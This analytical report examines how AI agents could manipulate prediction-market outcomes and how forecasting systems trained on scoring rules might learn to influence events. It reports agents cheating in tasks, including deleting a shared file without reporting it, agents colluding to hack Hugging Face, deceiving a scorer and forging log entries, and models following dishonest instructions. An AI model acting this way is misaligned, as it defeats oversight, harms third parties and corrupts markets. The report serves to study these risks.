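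A test by Gressel and colleagues suggests that price was a bigger obstacle than the models' ability. They had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI agent. 46% installed a harmless app that the AI agent recommended, while 18% installed a different one that the human partner recommended. The human partners had only six hours of training, so the test doesn't show that the agent would beat an experienced scammer. Price has become less of an obstacle, because models of a given ability have been getting cheaper.

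Scam groups also keep their most skilled people for the last stage, when the victim hands over money, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. Manipulators may do the same, using an agent to find and contact targets, then having a skilled person take over when a large bet is at stake. The number of large attempts would then still depend on how many skilled people were available.

### A trading program that learned to post

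An agent may also start trying to influence people without being instructed to. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which a learning program could both trade and post on social media. The simulation replayed real orders for the shares of eight companies and one fund over five days. About every 30 seconds, the program chose two numbers based on its holdings and the order book. The first set how many shares it would buy or sell. The second set the mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, of a post that a small language model then wrote about the stock. The program's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what either number did.

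A simpler trader read a sample of the posts about once a minute. It used another model to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in whichever direction the posts leaned.

The learning program made an average profit of about $533 a day with posting switched off and about $803, or 50% more, with posting on. Posting raised its profit in seven of the nine securities. The simpler trader, which the program was misleading, lost 14% more, up from about $17 a day to $20, so it supplied only about 1% of the extra $270. The rest must have come from trading against the replayed orders, which real people had placed without seeing any of the posts.

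Chance could also explain much of the gain, because profits varied widely between runs. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the improvement is about 1.4 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance. Comparing runs of the same day might give a clearer result. Byrd also tested the program on its training data. When it traded alone, it made an average profit of more than $500 on that data but only about $20 on later data.

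The simpler trader followed a fixed rule, so it never learned to distrust the posts. Real traders would learn to, at least after losing money a few times. The experiment plausibly shows that a program controlling a language model can drift into price manipulation, but it is a poor guide to how much the program would earn.

### Bots on Polymarket

Automated trading is already common on prediction markets. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) covers all of the roughly 1.65 billion trades on the platform from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. It counts a wallet as automated if it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day, with a typical gap of less than a minute between orders. The 12,685 wallets that met this test were 0.5% of the total, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. Their share of the money was 55% in markets with less than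 15 minutes to run and 16% in those with more than a week.

A Bloomberg analysis of trading since January 2025 produced higher figures than Bitquery's. According to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, about 5% of wallets looked like bots and generated 75% of the volume. Much of the gap probably comes from how each analysis defined a bot, since Bloomberg's definition covered about ten times as large a share of wallets. Bitquery's strict test misses any bot that pauses or trades slowly.

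The two analyses also differ on whether automated traders make money. The high-volume accounts in Bloomberg's analysis made $131 million in total, most of which went to 823 users. Bitquery found that automated wallets lost about $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after fees, but it looked only at markets that opened and settled within the same nine days in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) covers six weeks of trading by nearly 12,000 accounts. Of the accounts that made at least 1,000 trades, 27% gained more than $1,000 and 33% lost more than $1,000. A few automated traders seem to make large profits, while many others lose money.

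These studies identify bots by their behaviour, which doesn't show whether a wallet uses an AI model. A simple script can trade around the clock, and an AI agent that placed one carefully chosen bet a day would look like an ordinary customer. Someone manipulating outcomes needs only a few bets, so the bots' share of trading is almost no help in estimating how many AI agents are trying to change events.

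### What stays expensive

Copies of an agent cost little, but each one needs money to bet with. A principal who stakes $300 in each of 200 markets needs $60,000 before the first contract pays out. Five-minute contracts return the money quickly enough that the principal can reuse the same $300 many times a day. A contract on next month's inflation figure ties it up for weeks.

Unreliable methods need even more capital. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and the event has a 30% chance without interference. An agent that can force the event one time in ten raises that chance to 37%. On 1,000 contracts, it gains an average of $70 before other costs, but it loses its $300 stake 63% of the time and has about a 10% chance of losing five such bets in a row. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that low success rates don't stop attackers who can make attempts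 at massive scale. That holds for phishing, where a failed email costs a few cents, but a manipulator also needs enough capital to cover the losing bets.

Trading fees also add up. The automated Polymarket account that paid the most in fees, swisstony, paid $6.2 million on 5.7 million trades, or about $1.09 per trade. Most of the agents in the survey experiment cost less than that per survey. Moving a price through large trades costs even more. The Atlantic Council's *Weaponizing the odds* presents a hypothetical in which a foreign government shifts a thin market with a single six-figure trade, and it treats cheap AI-generated content only as a supplement.

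When labour costs 4 cents, the account becomes the larger expense, even if a British verification code costs only 10 cents. Scammers told Gressel and colleagues that they often set up profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100. If an exchange demanded similar documents, the identity would make up nearly the whole cost of an attempt.

Physical presence hasn't become cheaper either. Herley notes that getting close to a million people costs a lot more than getting close to one. An agent can hire someone through an online job service, but if the plan costs 5 cents to produce and includes a $50 errand, the attempt costs $50.05.

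Agents still make mistakes, which accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, that rises to 60%. A principal could pay a person to check the work, but this quickly becomes the main expense. In the phishing study, human review raised the click rate by about two percentage points but cut the estimated profit from $66 an hour to $7.

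Profits from exploiting a prediction market are easier to collect than profits from other targets, because a winning event contract pays its holder unless the exchange withholds suspicious winnings. Herley observes that thieves struggle to turn stolen bank passwords into cash, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers and each accomplice who forwards the money is useful only once or twice. Ransomware groups often rent their software for a share of each ransom, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a figure of about 20% for that share.

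### Copies that give themselves away

Agents of the same type tend to make the same mistakes. In the survey experiment, Rilla and colleagues hid instructions in the page where a person wouldn't see them. All five types of agent that used the same open-source browser software obeyed one of these instructions in every run. Two commercial agents avoided that trap, but the survey recorded them trying to paste text in every run. An investigator who saw 40 accounts fall for the same unusual trap would have good reason to examine them together.

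Even if the accounts used the same agent, that wouldn't show that they had one owner, because thousands of unrelated people may use it. Investigators would need more specific evidence, such as shared funds or the same bet placed within a few seconds. A careful principal could also mix several types of agent. No single check in the experiment caught all nine types, even though nobody had trained the agents to avoid detection. The best signal was their written answers to open questions, which differed clearly from human answers for every type. Trading leaves no such text, so this method would work better on agents that send messages than on agents that only place bets.

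### Cheap agents on the other side

Defenders and rival traders can also use cheap agents. *Small World*, an analysis of criminals who pursue the same victims, shows that several attackers always extract less in total than a single attacker would. Competition should limit manipulators' winnings in the same way, though it doesn't make a contract's result more trustworthy.

Filters have to become more accurate as attacks get cheaper. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the point at which attacking stops paying. Defenders have to block more than

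1 − c/b

of all attempts, where c is the cost of an attempt and b is the benefit if defenders don't block it. On the figures of Heiding and colleagues, an AI phishing email that reaches its target earns about $1.72 on average and costs 5 cents, so a filter would have to stop 97.1% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers also tested as a filter, recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, just enough to make the scheme unprofitable. If the cost fell to 2 cents, the filter would have to stop 98.8%.

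The model raised no false alarms on the 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so few emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make the filter unusable for most people. Newer models should be better at filtering phishing emails, but they also write better ones. Heiding and colleagues believe that language models help phishers more than they help defenders.

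Exchanges have an advantage over email users because they choose which contracts to offer. One Polymarket account traded in more than 200,000 markets between September 2025 and August 2026. Using an agent to check the rules of 200,000 contracts for weak settlement sources would cost $8,000 at 4 cents each, or $270,000 at the $1.35 that Carlini and colleagues paid to check an extension. Polymarket collected about $346 million in fees over the same period. The real cost would be lower because many of the contracts share a template.

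Finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the extensions' developers, and only one replied and fixed the problem. The owners of small data sources may have just as little reason to act. A weather service gains nothing from bets on its thermometer readings, but it would have to pay to protect the thermometers. If it doesn't, the exchange can still settle the bets using readings from several stations or drop the contract.

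## Scruples, accomplices and opponents

Almost nobody heats a weather service's thermometers to win a bet, even though the service may have little reason to protect them from gamblers. The worked example of a person and an AI agent in the same market left out several possible reasons for this, because neither of them had any scruples and nobody tried to stop them. The claim that AI agents would go further than people because they have no competing interests can mean that an agent has nothing to lose and no objection to the task, that it needs no accomplice who might refuse or inform, or that nobody is pushing the result the other way. In the inequality for when manipulation pays, scruples add to m, an unreliable accomplice raises the chance of punishment q, and an opponent lowers the chance of success s.

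### Telling a machine to cheat

An agent without scruples may still have a principal who has some. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so anyone could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of these ways:

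- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- **Training data.** The participant chose examples of honest or dishonest reporting for the machine to learn from.
- **A goal.** The participant set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to write rules, but only 12% to 16% were when they set a goal. The rate was in between when they used training data. The pattern was the same whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

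The machine could earn more only by lying, but people who set the dial never had to tell it to lie. A trader who would never write "heat the sensor" might similarly tell an agent to make as much money as possible from weather contracts. The stakes were small and nobody faced punishment, so we can't estimate from the study how many traders would do this. But it suggests that a principal's restraint depends on how explicit the instruction has to be, and people usually give AI agents goals rather than rules.

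In other studies, participants wrote plain-language instructions for either a person or an AI model to follow. Human agents and GPT-4 followed honest instructions about equally often, 96% and 97% of the time, but human agents followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, human agents followed fully dishonest instructions 26% of the time, GPT-4o did so 61% of the time, and the other models did so even more often.

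Köbis and colleagues tested models that are old by now. They also found that explicitly banning the particular kind of cheating made the models comply less with requests to cheat, but usually didn't stop them completely. A broker that offers trading agents to its customers could add such a ban, but a manipulator who runs the model privately would leave it out.

### Choosing a model

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report that in all 240 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused a request to design manipulative trading. However, they tried only one prompt, and they note that one model's refusal doesn't limit what a person can find.

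An agent can also misbehave when nobody has asked it to. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which the company repeated each variant five times. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

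The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
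| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rate depends heavily on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, without prompting any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. When the researchers asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

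Cheating on a task is different from helping a user break the law. A manipulator wants an agent that ignores other people's rules but follows the manipulator's instructions. A model that cheats in half of its runs could be a poor choice, because it might claim to have sent 200 emails when it had sent none. A model that never takes shortcuts might carry out a dishonest instruction reliably. The two tendencies may still be related, since InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

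Whether an agent refuses therefore depends on the model, and a manipulator can choose the model. If 19 out of 20 models refuse a request, the manipulator will use the twentieth. Several of the worst performers in Gray Swan's test were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can also retrain these models to refuse fewer requests.

Refusals by the other 19 models can still help if those models are the more capable ones. The agent in the earlier example would lose money if it could raise the chance of the event only to 50%, so a manipulator whose best willing model could do no better would have no reason to try. This protection ends once a willing model becomes slightly more capable.

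Restraint in popular models matters more when the principal isn't trying to manipulate an outcome. Someone who asks an agent to make money on event contracts will probably choose a model for its price or ability. If trading gave agents reason to cheat as often as Gray Swan's scenarios do, which nobody has shown, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times in 1,000 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. The choice of model would then greatly affect how much manipulation happened without the principal intending it.

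### What match-fixers need other people for

Match-fixing shows why schemes that depend on accomplices often fail. In 2004 Ante Šapina, a gambler in Berlin, bribed the German football referee Robert Hoyzer. In a cup match that August, Hoyzer awarded two penalties to Paderborn, a third-tier club, and sent off a player from Hamburg, a much stronger team. Paderborn won 4–2. The following January, other referees told the German football association that they suspected Hoyzer, who confessed and told investigators about others involved. A court sentenced both men to prison.

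Each extra accomplice adds to this risk. If each one independently has a chance r of informing, the chance that at least one of k accomplices informs is

1 − (1 − r)^k

With r at 5%, a scheme with one accomplice has a 5% chance of exposure, and a scheme with eight has a 34% chance. People who turn the fixer down can also report the scheme. Suppose half the people a fixer approaches refuse, and one in ten of those who refuse reports the approach. To recruit eight accomplices, the fixer will typically face about eight refusals, and the chance that at least one of those people reports the scheme before it starts is 57%.

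Accomplices also want money. The most that anyone could win in the earlier thin market was $700, so eight accomplices sharing all of it would get $87.50 each, and few players would risk a career for that. Fixers therefore prefer events that one or two people can decide. At Lord's cricket ground in 2010, the fixer Mazhar Majeed arranged for two Pakistani bowlers to bowl three illegal deliveries at agreed moments, with their captain's involvement. The scheme needed only a few people, but Majeed's supposed client was an undercover reporter.

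AI agents could replace some of these people by doing much of the work of researching a fixer's target, approaching possible recruits and placing the bets. If a scheme needed five helpers to follow a dishonest instruction, and each complied independently at the rates in the die-roll study, all five would comply 1.3% of the time if they were people and 70% of the time if they were AI agents. Real accomplices are usually friends or paid criminals rather than strangers in an experiment, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

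But no AI agent could have replaced Hoyzer, because only the referee could award the penalties. The person who controls the result can still refuse, demand more money or go to the police. An agent that approached a hundred referees would be more likely to find a corrupt one, but many more honest referees could also report it. Agents reduce the risk from accomplices most when the result depends on a website or data feed that can be changed without bribing anyone.

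### Agents that recruited one another

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, using one specified flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to investigate how the agents behaved. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

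On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible discovered that it could leave messages for other agents by creating folders in a shared software store. Other agents found the messages, often while looking for their own ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any exercise. But they thought a scoring program would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

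This search led them to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined an attack on its servers. The investigators had an AI model classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to this classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classification carefully.

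Some agents took on roles similar to those in match-fixing. One with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their own budgets and asked them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their exercises. Some of the agents they approached needed persuading. One promised to take part, then tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its word. Another agent reasoned "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own chances were already close to zero, although it still had a large budget left.

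Very few agents refused to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. This is a better measure of willingness than 700 out of 1,200, because many of the agents that didn't take part weren't active on the board at the time. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that stayed out entirely because it considered the attack malicious. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

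The agents were also inconsistent about what they refused to do. One agent had found working Hugging Face passwords and designed the malicious upload that gave access to the servers. Yet the same agent vetoed another agent's suggestion to email a researcher for access to some data, because it regarded the email as deceptive. This is only one case, but it suggests that knowing whether a model would hack a data source does little to help us predict whether it would pester a journalist.

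### Would copies of an agent help a gambler?

The agents needed little inducement to cooperate, which is the most troubling result for anyone who worries about schemes run by many copies of an agent. Nobody paid them, and the investigators didn't notice any agents leaving the work to others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A human recruit who learns that hundreds of colleagues are already cheating may feel the same pressure, but among hundreds of people, someone would probably reveal the scheme.

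But the 90% figure applies to an unusual group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most of those that found the message board had been looking for a way to cheat. The exercises told the agents to hack something, and many were impossible to complete honestly. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so the behaviour wasn't unique to the research model. An OpenAI researcher also said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations.

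The agents had a common goal as well. A trick that fooled the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible exercise, and using it wouldn't have left less for the others. But in a prediction market, one agent's winnings leave less for the others. If 700 agents working for 700 principals found the same thin market and shared its $700 equally, each would get $1, so an agent that found the market first would do better to keep it secret. If all 700 worked for one principal, they would have no such conflict, and the Hugging Face case would be a closer comparison.

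Copies can also share a mistake. The agents spent days trying to evade a scoring check that did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours. A person with a different background might have questioned sooner whether the check existed. If the copies all misread a contract's settlement rules, they could lose their principal's money in every market at once.

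The agents' coordination wasn't very good either. Agents could reserve shared equipment by posting a "hold", but other agents sometimes ignored it. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of the investigated period, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

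A group of agents can leave far better evidence than a group of match-fixers. The investigators had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries that agents had created while practising how to disguise their actions, though those the investigators found were all small and obvious. A manipulator who ran the agents privately could delete the records.

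Analysing the evidence used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. This could have made the agents look more honest than they were. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact the report, although the investigators say it made no other important redactions without disclosing them. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigation wasn't truly independent on these terms and that it left out related break-ins before and after those dates.

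Some of the few agents that considered reporting the attack didn't see an easy way to do it, and others decided it wasn't their job. Cricket and tennis have dealt with a similar problem by requiring players to report corrupt approaches. They can ban a player who fails to report one, even if the player turned it down. AI developers could give agents a channel for reporting misconduct and train them to use it. That would restore some of the risk of being informed on, at least for manipulators who use those developers' models. It would also produce false reports, since an agent may mistake an unusual but legitimate instruction for a crime.

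### When the losing side can fight back

A manipulator wins money from somebody else, who in traditional betting is often a bookmaker, because bookmakers take the other side of their customers' bets. Many bookmakers therefore look for suspicious betting and report it to sports authorities. An exchange that only matches traders earns its fees whoever wins, so it has a weaker incentive to watch for manipulation, and detection depends more on the traders who stand to lose.

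Each of those traders may have too little at stake to justify monitoring the settlement source. Suppose a manipulator is going to win $700 from 100 traders, or $7 from each, and that watching the source closely enough to prevent this would cost $20. The traders would benefit from sharing that expense, but it would be a waste of money for any one of them to pay it alone. If an AI agent could do the job for $1, even a single trader would find it worthwhile, provided the chance of tampering was more than one in seven. Cheap agents therefore help the losing side most when the main obstacle is the cost of monitoring.

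Traders who sell very unlikely outcomes have much more to lose. Someone who sold 1,000 of the Paris temperature contracts at half a cent each would have received $5 and risked $995. Even a 1% chance of tampering would cost that seller about $10 on average, twice what they received. They could pay for an agent to watch the sensor, but it would be easier to stop selling. The market makers in the five-minute Bitcoin contract similarly withdrew most of their offers when the finish was close.

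In Paris, the people who publicly flagged the strange readings weren't known to have bet on them. Infoclimat's members care about accurate weather records, and Hallali's business depends on them. People who use a measurement for something other than betting may watch it even when the bets on it are tiny. Contracts on something that only bettors need to know, such as which words an executive will say on a call, lack this protection.

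Exposing manipulation helps the losers only if the exchange acts on it. The early warnings in Paris did not help the traders who had already lost, because Polymarket let the results stand.

The losing traders could also try to push the result back, though this may be just as illegal as the original manipulation. Whether they can depends on the contract. Once a sensor has recorded a false high of 22°C, cooling it doesn't lower the day's maximum. But traders can push the price of Bitcoin in either direction until the contract settles, so an opponent can reverse an early push. Contracts on a maximum, a minimum or whether something happens at least once are especially vulnerable, because one brief, successful manipulation decides them. Settling a temperature contract on the afternoon's average instead would give an opponent time to respond.

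### Agents on both sides

A simple contest model, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, helps to show what happens when both sides use agents. Suppose a manipulator puts in an amount of effort x, one large trader on the other side puts in y, and the manipulator's chance of winning is

x / (x + y)

The effort might be messages to an editor who has to decide whether to correct an article. Each side gains $700 if it gets its way, and each unit of effort costs k dollars. The manipulator chooses x to make the expected profit, 700x/(x + y) − kx, as large as possible. This requires

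700y / (x + y)² = k

The other trader faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both put in the same effort, x = y = 700/(4k). Each spends $175 and wins half the time, for an expected profit of $175.

If agents make effort 100 times cheaper for both sides, each side puts in 100 times as much. They still spend $175 each and win half the time. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, employees who bet on a deadline similarly spend effort cancelling out one another's work. In the contest over the article, however, much of the burden falls on the editor, who hasn't bet but receives 100 times as many messages. An editor who stops reading messages about the story will also miss genuine corrections.

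If only the manipulator has agents, however, and effort costs the manipulator a tenth of what it costs the other trader, the manipulator wins 10 times out of 11. Each side spends about $58, and the manipulator's expected profit rises to $579 while the other trader's falls to $6. If the other trader had equally good agents, the manipulator's expected profit would fall back to $175, which is less than the $200 expected penalty in the earlier example, so manipulation would no longer be worthwhile. But if manipulators gave up, their opponents would have less reason to keep paying for protection, and manipulation could become profitable again.

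In the model, the losing side acts as one trader and knows that a contest is under way. In practice, a manipulator can choose the time and the market, so an opponent has to watch constantly. But a single well-documented complaint to the exchange may defeat months of the manipulator's work, and the manipulator can't answer it by sending more messages.

If complaints are cheap, losing traders can file baseless ones to try to change the settlement after the event, which is another form of outcome manipulation. Suppose an exchange refunds losing traders when it suspects manipulation, and a trader who lost $7 can have an agent write a convincing complaint for 5 cents. Complaining then pays on average whenever the chance of a refund is above about 0.7%, whether or not anyone tampered with the result. A $5 deposit, returned only if the complaint succeeds, would discourage most baseless complaints.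 A baseless complaint with a 2% chance of success would lose the trader about $4.80 on average, while a well-founded one with an 80% chance would gain about $4.55.

Opponents may also cooperate instead of fighting. Alice and Bob, the traders in Chakraborty and Das's model, could profit by voting the same way without communicating. Agents built on the same AI model might find this easier, and in the Hugging Face incident agents with different exercises helped one another even when it reduced their own chances. If a manipulator and an opponent used copies of the same agent, the opponent's copy might put the other's success ahead of its own principal's money. Nobody appears to have tested this with event contracts. Until someone does, a trader who relies on an agent to guard against manipulation has some reason to choose a different AI model from the one manipulators are likely to use.

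## Forecasting systems rewarded for being right

An AI system could manipulate an outcome even if nobody has bet on it. Suppose a company trains a system to forecast events by rewarding it for accuracy. If the system can also send messages, publish articles or hire people, it can improve its score by making events easier to predict. The system could learn to do this during training without anyone intending it.

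### A score that favours certainty

Developers often reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. A common choice is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a loss, so lower is better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is

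q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when p equals q. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is, so a forecaster that can't affect the event can't reduce it.

An honest forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, and exaggerating it to 0.8 raises the loss to 0.28. But if the system makes the event 95% likely and says so, the loss falls to 0.0475. Making it 5% likely would work equally well, because the score rewards accuracy whichever outcome occurs. The system reports its beliefs honestly in both cases, so a rule that rewards honesty doesn't prevent it from manipulating the outcome.

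A gambler who can force either outcome would choose the unlikely one, because its contracts are cheaper. A forecaster judged by its Brier score would more often make the likely outcome certain, since that usually takes less influence. It would also not try to influence events that are already predictable, because even complete control over a 99% likely event would reduce its expected loss by only 0.0099.

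Liquidity doesn't limit this reward. The Paris trader needed sellers willing to risk their money, but training software just calculates the reward, so no counterparty loses a bet and complains. Making a 60% event certain saves the same 0.24 whether the event is a national election or a temperature reading in a small town. Training rewards therefore lack the protection that a thin market gives obscure events by leaving little to win, and those events are often the easiest to change.

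### Forecasts that change events

A forecast can change the event it predicts simply because people read it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this effect, explains that such a forecast can defeat or fulfil itself. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a scoring rule rewards such forecasts.

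In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. Under the Brier score, the 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected loss of 0.09, and the 60% forecast has a loss of 0.24. Announcing that a run is certain would raise its actual probability to 94.6% and reduce the expected loss to 0.054. A system that chose its forecasts purely for their score would therefore exaggerate the danger and help cause the run.

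Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, fails in some cases of this kind. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting honestly. For events with two possible outcomes, they can design a rule that keeps the error as small as they like, but it makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

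Keeping the forecast secret until the event is over would prevent this kind of influence. It wouldn't stop a system from emailing the bank's customers, since the emails would work even if nobody saw the forecast.

People have influenced events in both ways. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a 2014 forecast of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases, which helped trigger the international response that kept it from coming true. It also describes a dubious poll, apparently made by PredictIt users, that showed the musician Kid Rock leading a sitting senator. The price of the senator's contract fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running. The poll's makers may have wanted only attention or a quick profit, but they may also have affected who considered running.

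### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasts can also influence events by steering a decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) discusses an example in which a decision maker asks an AI system about two options. The first has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. The system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so higher is better. If it answers honestly, the decision maker picks the first option, and the system's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The decision maker never tries the first option, so the lie goes undiscovered.

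Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each forecaster's own. The scores then add up to zero. Steering the decision maker toward a predictable option raises everyone's score equally, so it no longer helps anyone. The decision maker also uses the most favourable forecast for each option, so one forecaster can't make a good option look bad by giving it a poor forecast.

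Hudson's proofs assume all forecasters have the same information and affect the result only through the decision maker's choice. A forecaster that can act secretly has an advantage over its rivals. The table shows the expected Brier losses when an event is initially 60% likely and the rival forecasts 0.6 without knowing what the other forecaster has done.

| What the forecaster does | Its own loss | The rival's loss | Lead over the rival |
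|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing, and forecasts 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Makes the event 95% likely and forecasts 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.17 | 0.1225 |
| Makes the event 5% likely and forecasts 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.35 | 0.3025 |

Making the event 95% likely reduces the forecaster's loss by 0.1925 and the rival's by 0.07. Joint scoring cancels this shared gain of 0.07 and leaves a lead of 0.1225, so almost two thirds of the incentive remains. Joint scoring also makes the unexpected outcome much more attractive, as in a bet, because the forecaster now benefits from the rival's mistake.

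The forecaster's lead over its rival equals the square of the gap between their forecasts. A forecaster that raised the probability from 60% to 65% would gain only 0.0025, so joint scoring gives little reward for weak influence. If the rival learned about the action and adjusted its forecast to match, the lead would disappear.

Another approach is to use the principal-aligned payments that Shi and colleagues studied, which reward a forecaster more when the outcome the principal prefers occurs. But a developer would have to state a preference for every question, and most developers have no preference on questions such as how warm it gets in Dallas.

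### Training on events that are already over

Training can teach a system to manipulate events only if the system can act before the event is decided and its reward depends on the result. Many developers rule this out by training on questions whose outcomes are already settled.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 settled Polymarket questions, and in a second experiment added 100,000 synthetic ones. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its basic reward was the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the best version had an average loss of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's own prices. The model couldn't have affected any of the events in training. It also placed no real bets, and the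 researchers calculated afterwards what it would have earned from trading.

More recent systems also learn to search for evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a model on 1,028 past events and let it search an archive containing only articles available on each forecast date. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) similarly trained a model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, and the model learned to make fewer searches, 2.25 per attempt instead of 3.8. These models take actions that affect their reward, but the actions can change only the information they have about the event.

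This kind of training gives a system no direct incentive to interfere, but it can't teach the system not to. A model that aims to report accurate probabilities and one that aims to minimise its loss by any means would behave identically on past events. They might differ only when given live questions and an email account. Hudson lists this as one way a forecaster could start to influence events without being trained to. These experiments don't show which aim the models learned, if either.

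### Training on tomorrow's events

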